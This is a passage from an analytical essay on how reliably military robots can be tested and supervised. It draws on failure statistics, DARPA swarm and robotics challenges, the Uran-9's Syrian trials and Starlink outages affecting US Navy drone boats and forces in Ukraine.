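Testing for common failures takes far fewer miles. The same hundred cars could show that their rate of reported crashes is no worse than that of human drivers by driving 1.6 million miles without one, which would take about a month. An army could therefore find out fairly quickly whether its robots often get stuck, but not whether they will, rarely, do something terrible.

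The 3/n rule requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure, according to *Statistics for Business*. Neither condition holds for long in war. The probability changes when the robots move from a farm track to a shelled wood, or when an enemy learns to use shadows against them. Strictly speaking, a software update also resets n to zero, because the earlier failure-free missions tested the old version.

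### The chance of a new kind of failure

After some testing, engineers know many of a robot's failure modes and want to know how many they have yet to see. Alan Turing worked on the same kind of problem while breaking German Enigma codes, and I. J. Good later published the method, which Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applies to software testing. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

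where n is the number of failures so far and f₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. To see why, remove one failure at random from the record and check whether its kind appears anywhere else. If it doesn't, that failure would have been a surprise to somebody who had seen only the others.

If 2,000 test missions produce 200 failures, and 12 kinds of failure occur only once, the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is 12 / 200 = 6%. The chance that the next mission produces a new kind of failure is 12 / 2,000 = 0.6%.

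Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a version that lets a developer check the estimate after every trial and stop when it is low enough. An ordinary confidence limit would be misleading here, because a developer who keeps checking will eventually stop when the estimate is low by chance. They tried the method on records of AI agents that write software, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. The chance that the next session would contain a new kind of failure began at around 15% and slowly fell below 10%, which took 3,045 sessions on average to certify.

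Relying partly on an AI judge reduced the number of sessions that needed a verified label to 896 but raised the total to 8,943. That could be a good trade for a software company, but it would be a poor one for an army because running a robot costs far more than checking what it did. The percentages depend on how finely the failures are sorted. If the 538 kinds were merged into 20, new kinds would soon stop appearing, although the agents would be no safer.

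All this assumes that testing resembles use. Li and colleagues write that the problem would be "hopeless" if the chance of a new failure could change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, because past trials would carry no information about future ones. If the change is known, the test results can be reweighted to account for it. Suppose winter missions made up 10% of the 2,000 tests but will make up half of the missions in the war, and three of the 12 one-off failures happened in winter. Each of those three then counts five times and each of the other nine counts 0.56 times, which raises the estimate from 0.6% to 1%. If nobody tested the robot in winter, reweighting can't correct the estimate.

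Trial and error also works better on a robot with a few common faults than on one with many rare ones. A robot with ten faults that each strike on one mission in 1,000 fails on about 1% of missions, and so does a robot with 10,000 faults that each strike on one mission in a million. If engineers fix every fault the first time it appears, then after 3,000 missions the first robot fails on only 0.05% of missions. The second still fails on 0.997%, because its engineers have fixed only about 30 of its faults. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that driverless cars may resemble the second robot, and that finding enough of their unknown hazards could then cost too much.

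Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, estimate how much of a system's work will take place in conditions for which it has too few examples. They split overall accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy in well-covered conditions + B × accuracy in thinly covered ones

B is the share of use that falls in thinly covered conditions. If a robot chooses the right path 98% of the time on familiar ground and 60% of the time elsewhere, its overall accuracy is 94% when B is 10% and 75% when B is 60%, even though the software is the same.

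Pal and colleagues found that about 95% of use in data from wearable motion sensors fell in conditions with fewer than five examples. They divided the conditions very finely, so having few examples of a condition doesn't necessarily mean a program will fail in it. A program that works at two angles of tilt will often work at an angle in between, even with no example of it.

### How quickly failures decline

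In 1964 the engineer J. T. Duane noticed a regular pattern in tests of aircraft accessories. Plotted on logarithmic scales, the total number of failures rose in a straight line with the hours of testing. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of American weapons testing, gives the formula that armed forces now use for the failure rate after T hours:

λ(T) = μβT^(β−1)

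Here μ sets the scale and β the speed of improvement. Reliability grows if β is below 1 and declines if it is above 1. With μ = 2 and β = 0.5, the formula gives these figures:

| Total hours of use | Failures so far | Current failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | One in 10 hours |
| 400 | 40 | One in 20 hours |
| 10,000 | 200 | One in 100 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | One in 1,000 hours |

Halving the failure rate takes four times as many hours of operation, because the most frequent faults show up first and engineers are left with the rare ones. A fleet of 1,000 robots working ten hours a day would reach a million hours in 100 days, while ten robots would need 27 years. Large fleets therefore become reliable sooner, if engineers can keep up with the faults, but they also expose more machines to each fault before it is fixed.

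The curve applies only to the conditions in which the hours accumulated. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that engineers test and fix in the cold and then test in the heat. Its reliability may fall even though it has fewer faults than before. By the table's figures, a robot with 400 hours on farm tracks would have about five failures in its next 100 hours there. If it spent those 100 hours in deep snow instead, and snow brought as many new faults as the farm tracks did at the start, it would have about 25 failures.

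An enemy who adapts can keep the robots near the beginning of the curve. If the enemy introduces a new countermeasure every 100 hours, and each one brings new faults on this scale, those faults alone cause a failure every five hours, however long the fleet has been in service. If the enemy introduces one every 400 hours, the new faults cause a failure every ten hours.

Evidence from real weapons supports the distinction between kinds of test. The National Research Council reports that reliability tends to be considerably lower in operational tests, which imitate use in the field, than in the developmental tests before them. It presents a comparison of 44 US Army systems from 1995 to 2004 and suggests four likely reasons for the gap, none of them specific to AI. In developmental tests, the users are unusually well trained, the enemy's systems and countermeasures are missing, the operators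 often know the sequence of events in advance, and simulations stand in for some of the system's functions.

### When one fault disables the whole fleet

Steady losses and a catastrophe can produce the same average. The table compares ways a fleet of 1,000 robots could lose an average of ten a day.

| Source of the risk | Average daily loss | Chance of losing every robot in one day |
|---|---|---|
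| Each robot has its own 1% chance of failing | 10 | Practically zero |
| A shared fault has a 1% chance of disabling all of them | 10 | 1% |
| Each robot has a 0.9% chance of its own, plus a 0.1% chance of a shared fault | 10 | 0.1% |
| Four software versions run 250 robots each, and each version has a 1% chance of failing | 10 | One in 100 million, if the versions fail independently |

If faults are independent, an army would lose more than 25 robots in one day less than once a century, so it can plan its spares. If only a tenth of the risk is shared across the fleet, the chance of losing the whole fleet at some point in a year is still about 31%.

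The National Research Council explains that code responds identically every time it performs the same operation, so a situation that defeats one robot will also defeat its copies. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) warns of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of autonomous weapons attack friendly forces. According to Gizmodo's summary, hacking, enemy manipulation, unexpected interactions with the environment or a simple software error could cause this.

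Shared faults are also harder to rule out by testing. If 1,000 robots each run for 30 days without a failure, the army has 30,000 robot-days of evidence against individual faults, and the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.01% on each robot's daily chance of failure. For a fault that would affect the whole fleet on the same day, the army has only 30 trials, and the upper limit is about 10% a day.

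Remotely controlled robots share a weakness in the communications link, but their operators' mistakes are more likely to be independent. A driver who misjudges a crater loses one robot, and the next driver may go around it. Running several software versions is an attempt to make the mistakes of onboard AI independent too, but it multiplies the testing, and versions trained on the same data may well make the same mistakes.

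### Finding failures without going to war

Simulation is an alternative to learning from real losses. Three million simulated missions without a failure would put an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate, but only in the simulated world. Chadwick and colleagues argue that armed forces need simulators because their historical data is often too scarce or unreliable to train a model on. They also build in surprises, such as an increase in the missiles' range after a number of battles. They propose drawing the new range at random around 50, 55 or 60 kilometres to make easy, medium and hard versions. An agent gets a full point for winning and half a point for recognising the danger and calling off the mission. This scoring rewards noticing trouble in general, which could help with surprises that nobody simulated.

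Boult and colleagues object that any method of generating novelties must be incomplete, because it can only generate what belongs to a closed world that somebody defined. This is logically correct, but a simulator that found 90% of serious faults would still save many robots. A more practical objection comes from American weapons testing, where problems between connected systems, the kind of interaction Perrow's theory is about, often appear first in operational tests. The National Research Council suspects that this happens because developmental tests use simulation.

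Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification for every possible input, which no number of trials can do. Engineers could prove, for example, that a robot always brakes in time for an obstacle it has detected. At 15 kilometres an hour, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and brakes that slow it by 3 metres per second every second, the robot needs 3.7 metres to stop. If ice cuts the braking to a third, it needs 9.5 metres. The proof is still correct, but its assumption about the brakes is false. Verification is much more useful if the robot can measure its own braking and slow down when that assumption fails. However, the robot can't adjust in this way for a flooded crater that its sensors never register as an obstacle.

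Varied training data leaves fewer situations unfamiliar. Pal and colleagues suggest identifying which conditions with little training data account for most of the risk, and collecting more data on those. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Five kinds of terrain, four of weather, three of light, four loads and five levels of jamming make 1,200 combinations, or 6,000 test runs at five runs each. Including ten enemy tactics would raise that to 60,000 runs.

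More general AI might not need an example of each combination. *RAPid-Learn* (2022), a method for robots whose plans fail, defines novelty as something a machine cannot work out from its experience or by using its "cognitive abilities". By that definition, a machine that reasons better encounters less novelty. A person who has never seen a particular flooded crater knows that water can hide a deep hole, and slows down or goes around. An AI with that general knowledge could do the same, even if its training included no flooded craters. If this worked reliably, it would undermine the claim that the dangers of each new environment can be learned only through losses.

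The coding agents that Li and colleagues studied are fairly general AI systems, and their record gives some reason for caution. The flexibility that lets them take on many different tasks also gives them more ways to fail. The percentages don't transfer to robots, because coding differs from driving and newer agents may fail less often, but flexibility probably adds ways for robots to fail too. A simple robot stops when it meets a strange obstacle, while a more capable one improvises, which gives testers many more behaviours to examine. If every robot runs the same general model, they also share its misjudgements.

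A robot could also ask for help when events don't match its predictions. But in the CartPole experiment, changing the strength of the push made the program's predictions less accurate without making it perform worse. A supply robot that called its operator after every such mismatch would raise many false alarms, which reduce fan-out.

### Surprises and failed deployments

None of these methods can guarantee that engineers have found every failure mode, so we can reasonably expect some surprises, though the first deployment may still succeed. Suppose testing has reduced the chance of a new kind of failure to 0.1% per mission. If it stays there, the first 100 missions have about a 90% chance of passing without a surprise, but at least one is practically certain over 10,000 missions.

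American weapons programmes often, but far from always, fail to meet their reliability requirements. According to the National Research Council, 30% of 170 systems reviewed since 1985 had not demonstrated the required reliability. In a separate review in 2011, nine out of 15 had not. Most of these systems were probably not autonomous, and a system that falls short in testing may still be useful in war. Still, if complex new equipment always failed at first, these shares should be closer to 100%.

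The harm from an unforeseen failure depends on what the robot does. If a water carrier gets stuck, the loss is a machine and some water, but an armed robot that mistakes its own side for the enemy could end the programme. The Good–Turing estimate counts each as one new kind of failure. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that no amount of sampling can limit the expected harm if an extremely rare event could do unlimited damage.

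RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes a similar dilemma for cars. Early release might make them safe sooner and save more lives overall, but a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry. Kalra and Paddock suggest pilot studies as an intermediate step. A pilot study of 20 supply robots, each working ten hours a day, would log 10,000 hours in 50 days. On the growth curve above, that would reduce failures to one per 100 hours, and a shared fault could disable at most 20 machines. But an enemy has little reason to develop countermeasures against 20 robots, so a small pilot is least likely to reveal the failures that an enemy would cause once there were 1,000.

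## Experiments with one operator and many robots

DARPA's OFFSET programme was a large practical test of supervised autonomy. Its goal was for one person to direct up to 250 small drones and ground robots in a built-up area. Two teams, led by the American defence contractors Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, tested their systems in exercises between 2018 and 2021, and DARPA made the task harder each time.

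### What each exercise added

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes how Northrop Grumman's system changed. The team tested its basic software indoors in New York in March 2018 and moved to a military training site in California that October. The robots used ordinary Wi-Fi at first, which left large dead zones among the concrete buildings. Somebody also had to survey the site and install access points before the robots could start, which is hardly possible in a town the enemy holds.

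The team then bought mesh radios, which solved the problem by passing messages from robot to robot and so around corners. But with more than a few tens of robots, so many radios transmitted at once that the network became practically unusable. A trial with ten robots would not have revealed this. After working on the fault with the supplier of the messaging software, the team wrote its own protocol, in which a robot sends a message once to the whole group instead of a separate copy to each of 200 recipients.

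At an exercise in Mississippi in December 2019, Prabhakar, Abraham and colleagues tried a way of making robots depend less on the network, which they describe in *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020). A user shaded an area on a tablet, and each of four rovers planned its own search of it. They designed the method so that a rover that lost contact would keep searching by itself.

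Before the next exercise, held in Washington State in 2020, Northrop Grumman's engineers built a tool that cut the time needed to write a new group behaviour from weeks to hours. Taranta and colleagues credit the behaviours written with this tool for a substantial improvement in performance. Fixing faults quickly matters as much as finding them, because a fault that takes weeks to fix may still be there at the next trial.

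Raytheon BBN's team found live video of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact, so its commander worked from icons on a three-dimensional map. This saves bandwidth, but the commander sees only what the robots' software has recognised. OFFSET made recognition easy by representing people, bombs and clues with printed square codes.

### The final trials

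The last exercise took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, in a mock town about 300 metres across with some 45 buildings. The robots had to search the town for a target and secure it. Bluetooth devices represented the enemy and could disable a robot that came too close.

Raytheon BBN's commander wore a virtual-reality headset and gave orders such as "surveil this building". Software then picked suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle planned its own route. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers with an unqualified yes, but the robot counts behind that answer need explanation.

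| Trial | Robots available | Robots deployed | People giving orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raytheon BBN, 16 November, first 35 minutes | 91 real | 74 real | One |
| Raytheon BBN, 16 November, whole session | 91 real, 30 simulated | 103 | One |
| Raytheon BBN, 18 November | 140 real, 50 simulated | 110 | Two |
| Northrop Grumman, end of the exercise | 274 real at the site | 174 real at once | One |

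On 16 November, the plan was to send out all 91 real vehicles at once for an audience of visitors, but 17 of them, or 19%, didn't deploy in the opening period. The commander's total passed 100 vehicles only because it included simulated ones, which couldn't crash, block a real drone or run into the fake enemy. Northrop Grumman's figure is stronger evidence because all 174 robots, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, were real. The team kept some of its other 100 robots in reserve, so not all of those were failures.

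Many robots that set off came back early. By the fifteenth minute on 16 November, most of the drones had returned to the launch area because they had been disabled by an enemy device, had finished their tasks or were low on battery. Staff then changed the batteries, and someone walked among the drones with a device that revived the disabled ones, which would have been lost in a war.

Crowding was another problem. Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, explain that satellite positioning could be wrong by up to five metres, so the team parked its vehicles five metres apart in a small launch area. When dozens of drones took off together, they blocked one another's paths and used battery power hovering while they searched for a clear path. The commander had to "nudge" some upwards or cancel their orders.

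Before the exercise, Brown and Adams had simulated hundreds of launches at the site. Wider spacing reduced the total time that drones spent blocked, and so did launching in three waves instead of one, though six waves were no better than one. After the exercise, they ran the real plan of 16 November through the simulator 20 times. It correctly predicted jams over the launch area, but it also predicted a jam around a heavily defended building where none had occurred. The simulator did not include enemy devices, which had disabled the real drones before they could block one another.

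### Weather, networks and doorways

The next day, gusts reached 28 miles an hour, the strongest in which Raytheon BBN's team had operated. The team had planned to use 118 real vehicles, but its mobile phone network kept failing for the first hour and a half. This was a clear case of common-cause failure, because each time the team restarted the network, it also had to restart every vehicle.

When the drones finally launched, those of one older model began falling almost immediately. The commander couldn't order the rest back until position reports were working again. Adams and colleagues think the wind probably tilted the drones beyond a limit in their settings, after which they stopped correcting their balance. This fits the claim that unfamiliar conditions expose hidden faults. It is weaker support for the idea that remote control avoids such faults, because a drone with a human pilot usually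 relies on the same kind of software to stay level.

Errors in their sensors and position estimates kept Northrop Grumman's ground robots from driving precisely enough to enter buildings, so the team took part mostly in the opening phase of deployment and reconnaissance. The 174 robots that one person directed were therefore mainly looking around, not clearing a town. Onboard perception has improved since 2021, and newer robots might be able to get through doorways, but the operator would then also have harder decisions to make.

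That operator had help from a commander who decided what the fleet should do, an engineer who monitored the condition of the robots and the network, and a specialist from the radio manufacturer. A field officer also led eight or nine people who placed, repaired and recovered vehicles and kept the site safe. Counting everybody, there were about 13 robots per person. Taranta and colleagues expect to need fewer field staff as the technology matures, and some of the field staff were there only because it was a test. Even so, an army that planned for one person per 174 robots would have far too few people.

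Both systems also relied on central software whose failure could disable the whole fleet. Taranta and colleagues acknowledge that the operator can't command a robot if their program for assigning tasks fails or can't reach that robot. They propose running copies of the program on the robots, which would again address a weakness by adding onboard autonomy.

### Orders to groups and help for individuals

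Earlier experiments found that one person could handle perhaps a dozen robots. In OFFSET, one person could handle far more because a single order could go to many robots. On 16 November, the commander prepared an order for nearly 60 vehicles. Northrop Grumman's operator could send out every available robot with nine orders and 14 shapes drawn on a map.

However, operators usually have to sort out problems one robot at a time. Suppose an order takes one minute to prepare and sends 60 drones out for 15 minutes. One person could then keep 900 drones busy. If one drone in ten needs a minute of individual help per flight, the limit drops to about 130, and if half of them do, it drops to 29. These numbers are illustrative and ignore queues, but they suggest why a fleet that is easy to direct when few drones need help could overwhelm its operator on unfamiliar ground.

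One commander told Adams and colleagues of feeling "red lined" when the software couldn't be trusted to choose vehicles and each had to be picked by hand. In one session the software had been assigning tasks to both real and simulated drones, and a wrong choice could have launched a real drone close to the safety crew. In Taranta and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the operator had no useful order to give when hardware failed or the automation wasn't good enough, and robots stood idle.

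### How hard the commanders worked

Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3%) were above the overload threshold.

That percentage is not very reliable. It comes from two people, both of whom had helped develop the system since 2017 and used it for several hours a week. Because of rain, four of the twelve sessions took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated the visual part of the workload, probably one of the largest, using an average from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. The noise meter failed most of the time, and they replaced the missing readings with random values similar to the good ones. Some errors probably made the workload estimate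 too high, though, because stress raises heart rate and breathing, which the method tended to count as physical effort.

On 16 November, overload made up 16% of the estimates while the visitors were watching and the commander was trying to free blocked drones, but under 5% afterwards. The longest unbroken stretch of overload lasted four and a quarter minutes, during the network failures of 17 November, when hardly anything was flying. Whether something was going wrong was therefore a better guide to the commander's workload than the number of robots in the air.

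Delayed information also caused strain. One commander recalled a session in which the team kept giving orders even though the position reports were at least half a minute old: "We were flying blind." The reports were late even though nobody was jamming the network.

Adding a second commander on 18 November helped only partly. The two split the town between them. One felt that this lowered the workload, but the other felt that it increased the workload, because they had to talk more and work out whose orders had caused what near the boundary. The researchers had measurements only for the commander who found it easier.

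### What the sites and robots left out

OFFSET's operators could rehearse, since they had maps of the town's walls, kerbs and power lines and worked there for over two weeks. Raytheon BBN's vehicles cost $750 to $3,900 each, so losing one mattered little. Its drones flew for 10 to 20 minutes before staff changed their batteries. The mock enemy disabled robots at close range but didn't attack the radio links.

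Success under these conditions shows that one well-trained person can direct more than a hundred robots on a short search, but it is weak evidence that a supply robot could cover 15 kilometres under jamming. The failures are a better guide to combat. Networks collapsed, reports arrived late and drones fell in strong wind without any enemy interference, and such problems are unlikely to be rarer when an enemy is trying to disrupt the robots.

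### When the number of robots changes

In war, the number of robots under one operator would rise and fall as machines are lost, return or pass between operators. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect the operator. They recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. Partway through each clip one drone vanished, and the participant had to name its colour and rate the workload from 1 to 7.

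Sixteen participants watched clips of 4 to 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. These small changes made little difference to accuracy. But participants tended to find a given number of drones harder to watch when the previous clip had shown more drones than when it had shown the same number, and equally hard or easier when it had shown fewer. Hunt and colleagues call this lingering effort "workload residue". Several participants still described immediate relief when the number fell, so an operator who has just lost two robots may feel relieved yet find the remaining ones more tiring to watch than usual.

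The other 18 participants watched between 8 and 24 drones, and the number changed by 4 to 16 at a time. When it changed by eight or more, accuracy fell after an increase and rose after a decrease, while the lingering effect on workload faded. Hunt and colleagues had proposed that a big enough change would override the lingering effort by giving people a mental reset, and they count the fading as support for this. However, they also state the hypothesis as a prediction that larger changes would move workload further from its usual level, and the ratings show the opposite.

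Hunt and colleagues advise designers to add robots gradually where possible, which seems sensible. They also suggest using larger changes in the number of robots to end operators' lingering effort. This is riskier when adding robots, because accuracy fell after large increases. However, the participants only watched the robots. As the researchers point out, software can do most of this monitoring, and real operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

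### Restricting the link on purpose

In its earlier Robotics Challenge, set up after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, DARPA deliberately weakened the communications link between the operators and their robots. Teams sent a robot into a mock disaster area to do jobs such as opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. Several people could control one robot together, whereas in OFFSET one person controlled many.

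At the trials in December 2013, the organisers switched the connection every minute between a better setting and one with a tenth of the capacity and ten times the delay. At the finals in June 2015, once a robot was indoors, its fast connection worked only in one-second bursts, with gaps of up to 30 seconds. Between bursts, the robot had 9.6 kilobits per second, roughly an 800th of what an ordinary video feed needs.

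Nobody can steer a robot moment by moment over such a link, so operators typically waited for a fresh image or laser scan, marked a valve or a foothold on it, and checked and approved the movement the software proposed. The robot carried out the movement during the gap. People still did most of the interpreting and planning, but the robot had to balance and control its limbs on its own.

The finals also removed the safety lines that had caught falling robots in 2013. Three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks within the hour. The winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, had finished well down the field in 2013. Its rebuilt robot could kneel and roll on wheels, which avoided much of the risk of walking. Many other robots fell while getting out of a vehicle, opening the door or crossing rubble, and only one got up again by itself. Several leading teams later attributed some of their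 falls and delays to operator mistakes.

The teams were experts who had years to prepare for tasks they mostly knew in advance. The contest is good evidence that a robot can do useful work over a very poor link with modest onboard autonomy, but not that this saves labour, since a whole team looked after each machine.

### Underground

In DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, teams sent robots to search a mine in 2019, an unfinished nuclear power station in 2020 and a course built in a Kentucky cavern in 2021. The robots had to find objects such as backpacks and dummies of survivors and report each object's position to within five metres. Rock and concrete blocked radio signals, and only one person per team could communicate with the robots.

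Continuous remote control was impossible over much of the course. Robots dropped small radio relays behind them, explored beyond the last one and returned into range to report. This lost-link behaviour is more ambitious than stopping or backing up, because losing contact is a normal part of the robot's job. The power station added stairs, which stop most wheeled vehicles, and several teams brought walking robots to the later rounds.

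In the final, the two best teams each scored 23 out of a possible 40 points, one for each object they reported correctly. CERBERUS, an international university team with walking robots, won the tie-break. *ASAP-MO* (Vannini, Dubois and colleagues, 2025) cites the contest to show how hard it can be to oversee a fleet. Of all these tests, this one came closest to a novel environment, since the teams had not seen the course. Robots with a great deal of onboard autonomy, built by some of the world's best laboratories, missed over 40% of the objects there, though they found more than half of them in places where a purely teleoperated robot would soon have lost its signal.

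### Two robots and one base station

Vannini and colleagues tested a smaller version of the same problem in Quebec, in a mock nuclear inspection with bright lamps in place of radiation sources. A 500-kilogram ground robot mapped the outside of a building and looked for a way in. A 65-kilogram tracked robot then received the map and searched the inside. An operator could switch between controlling the two robots from a single base station.

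Most of the difficulties were with the radio link, even though the robots never went further than about 100 metres. The first radios, at 5 gigahertz, had poor reception through walls and picked up interference from the building's Wi-Fi. Replacements at 915 megahertz reached further indoors but carried less data, and could transmit camera images and three-dimensional maps only with a clear line of sight. The team eventually sent a view of each robot's computer screen instead of the raw data.

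An operator could see the robot directly for 68% of the driving time. The robots averaged about 1.15 kilometres an hour in those runs, including stops, and 0.85 when driven from the base station, based on the distances and times that Vannini and colleagues list. Remote driving may not explain the difference, because the routes and tasks also differed, but both speeds are far below the 15 kilometres an hour at which a supply robot might cross open country.

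One failure would have been easy to miss. The robot's camera picked up a lamp on the ground, but its laser scanner measured distances in a flat band that passed above the lamp, so the software could not place the reading on the map. The map therefore showed no radiation even where the camera was pointing straight at the source. An operator who knew about the mismatch could allow for it, but one who was looking after several robots and relied on the map would have sent people into a room that looked safe.

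At the final demonstration, soldiers with combat experience told the team about their own pair of robots, one large and one small. The soldiers control both through optical fibre, which limits each trip to about 150 metres.

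## Cases in which the control link failed

The soldiers in Quebec accept a 150-metre range limit because they can rely on an optical fibre. Most armed forces want more range, so they use radio or satellite links. These links failed in Syria, California and Ukraine for different reasons.

### A robot tank among low buildings

The Uran-9 is a remotely operated Russian ground vehicle the size of a small tank, armed with a 30-millimetre cannon, a machine gun and missiles. According to *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018), its makers designed it to work up to three kilometres from the operator, or up to six as part of a team of vehicles. The Russian military tested it in the Syrian war. In April 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Defence Ministry institute, described the results at a conference in St Petersburg.

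Among low-rise buildings, operators could control the vehicle from no more than 300 to 500 metres away. They lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. An operator 400 metres from the fighting is within range of ordinary machine guns, which defeats much of the purpose of taking the crew out of the tank.

Bendett points out that the official test video showed the Uran-9 on a large field with few obstacles. Radio waves have a clear path across a field, but in a town walls absorb and reflect them. That probably explains most of the lost range, though jamming or poor radios may have contributed. Radio engineers know that walls weaken signals, so the failure was foreseeable. A few days of trials in an empty town would probably have revealed the problem.

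The vehicle had other faults besides the control link. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* lists six firing delays and one complete failure of the cannon, unreliable rollers and suspension springs, and an optical system that often gave false signals. The weapons and sights had no stabilisation, so the vehicle had to stop before it could fire. There had been a sign of this in the test video, in which the vehicle fired its machine guns on the move but its cannon only when standing still.

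A person controlled the Uran-9 throughout, but human judgement didn't make up for the faults. Teleoperation, like onboard AI, can therefore fail in a new environment. Anisimov warned that an operator at a safe distance may struggle to understand what is happening around the vehicle and to respond in time.

More onboard autonomy might have helped when the vehicle lost its signal, for example by letting it back out of a dead zone. It would not have fixed the suspension or the cannon. If the software had also chosen the targets, the false signals from the optics could have made the vehicle more dangerous than one that stopped. Anisimov's proposed remedies included both secure communication channels and more autonomous navigation.

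Russia accepted the Uran-9 into service in 2019 anyway. Kohanets, in *From Hype to Humiliation*, reports no verified combat use in Ukraine, where Russian units have instead used improvised ground robots from small workshops. Kohanets writes for a Ukrainian state-backed outlet with a strong motive to mock the vehicle, but a 12-ton robot tank would be hard to hide in a war that both sides film constantly. The Syrian trial exposed many faults, as supporters of learning by failure would hope. But even if Russian engineers corrected them, the army didn't trust the vehicle enough to use it in its largest war in decades.

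Anisimov expected uncrewed vehicles to remain ineffective in combat for another 10 to 15 years. That was too pessimistic for simple robots, as Ukraine's 100,000 ground-robot missions show, although most didn't involve fighting.

### Two dozen drifting boats

In August 2025, two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats drifted off the coast of California for almost an hour during a test. A worldwide outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, had cut them off from their operators. The boats are meant to give the United States more options in a war with China. This account comes from *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report in Military Times based on internal Navy documents.

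Starlink had already caused problems that April, when the Navy tested boats and flying drones together. Controlling several vehicles at once took so much data that the network struggled to provide a solid connection. The Navy's safety report concluded that reliance on Starlink had "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". It also identified problems with radios from one supplier and a network system from another, so switching to a different satellite service might not have fixed the link. In the weeks before the August outage, the connection dropped intermittently in another series of tests, and the cause wasn't immediately clear.

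The mix of data in the Navy's tests isn't public, but boats that interpret their own camera images could send position reports instead of video, which would use far less bandwidth.

The boats were described as autonomous, yet they stopped when they lost their connection. The Navy didn't answer Reuters' questions, and there is no explanation in the documents Reuters describes. The most likely explanation is that "autonomous" meant supervised autonomy. Such a boat may hold its course and avoid other vessels by itself, but when the link drops, its supervisor can no longer step in, so stopping is sensible during a test near a busy coast. If so, the boats may have done what their designers intended, and the incident is weak evidence of whether they could have carried on.

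The boats may instead have needed a steady flow of instructions from people or programs elsewhere, which would make them examples of teleoperation or off-board AI, whatever the Navy called them. The heavy data use in April gives this some support. The Navy could test this by deliberately switching off the link, with an independent emergency stop in place, and watching what the boats do.

Stopping would be much worse in a war, since a drifting boat is easy to hit and an enemy might capture it. A boat that finished its patrol without a link would avoid drifting. If it was armed, its designers would have to decide whether it could fire without a link.

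Starlink has close to 10,000 satellites, which makes it hard for an enemy to destroy, but the satellites share ground software. On 24 July 2025, a failure of that software brought the network down for about two and a half hours, according to *Starlink back online overnight* (Protz, 2025). Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said that combat missions continued without live video. *Visame Ukrainos fronte užfiksuotas „Starlink“ veikimo sutrikimas* (Lrytas, 2025) describes another failure, on 15 September, that affected the whole Ukrainian front for about half an hour. Counting the August outage, the network failed three times in less than two months. Each was a common-cause failure that extra satellites might not have prevented.

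Bryan Clark, an expert on autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Reuters that Starlink's benefits outweigh the risk of an outage. He may well be right about hour-long outages, especially if the boats can wait, but his argument is weaker if someone can choose when the outage happens.

### Satellite service withheld on purpose

Musk may have cut Starlink service to Ukrainian forces as early as September 2022. Mint's *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022* carries a Reuters report that Musk told engineers to end coverage around Kherson while Ukraine was trying to retake the region. At least a hundred terminals went dark, as did surveillance drones, and a Ukrainian attempt to encircle Russian troops stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying what was wrong with it.

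Russian forces lost their service in early 2026. The Insider's *No connection* (2026) reports that they had been putting smuggled terminals on drones, which could then hit targets 50 to 250 kilometres behind the front. On 27 January, a drone reportedly controlled through such a terminal struck a passenger train and killed six people. By 31 January, terminals in Ukraine were losing their signal above 90 km/h, and on 2 February Ukraine announced that only registered terminals would keep working. Ziarul de Gardă's *Meduza* dates the mass cut-off of Russian terminals to the evening of 4 February.

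Many Russian command posts lost their live video, and some units went back to field telephones. A few pro-Russian sources mentioned trouble using ground robots to supply the front. Russia's deputy defence minister denied that the block had made its drone forces less effective.

Ukraine retook over 200 square kilometres in less than a week, or 49 by a more cautious count, but it had also moved large forces into the area. Russian attacks fell from 338 on 1 February to no more than 200 a day over the following week. The average for January and February was about 180 a day, so 1 February was unusually busy.

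The speed limit also applied to Ukraine's ordinary terminals. Ukraine's fast drones were exempt because they used special accounts on Starshield, the military version of Starlink (Militarnyi, *Restrictions on Starlink*, 2026). In October the exemption stopped working.

#### October 2026

During the night of 13–14 October, Starshield terminals on Ukrainian drones began to disconnect above certain speeds without warning, and units had to find the limit by testing. Interfax-Ukraine's *Zelenskyy* puts the thresholds at 72 to 161 km/h, depending on the equipment. The lower figures are close to the civilian limit, so some accounts may have lost their exemption. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) reports a threshold of 160 km/h on the first day and 60–80 km/h on the second, before it rose again. Militarnyi reports that it was back at 160 km/h by the second day.

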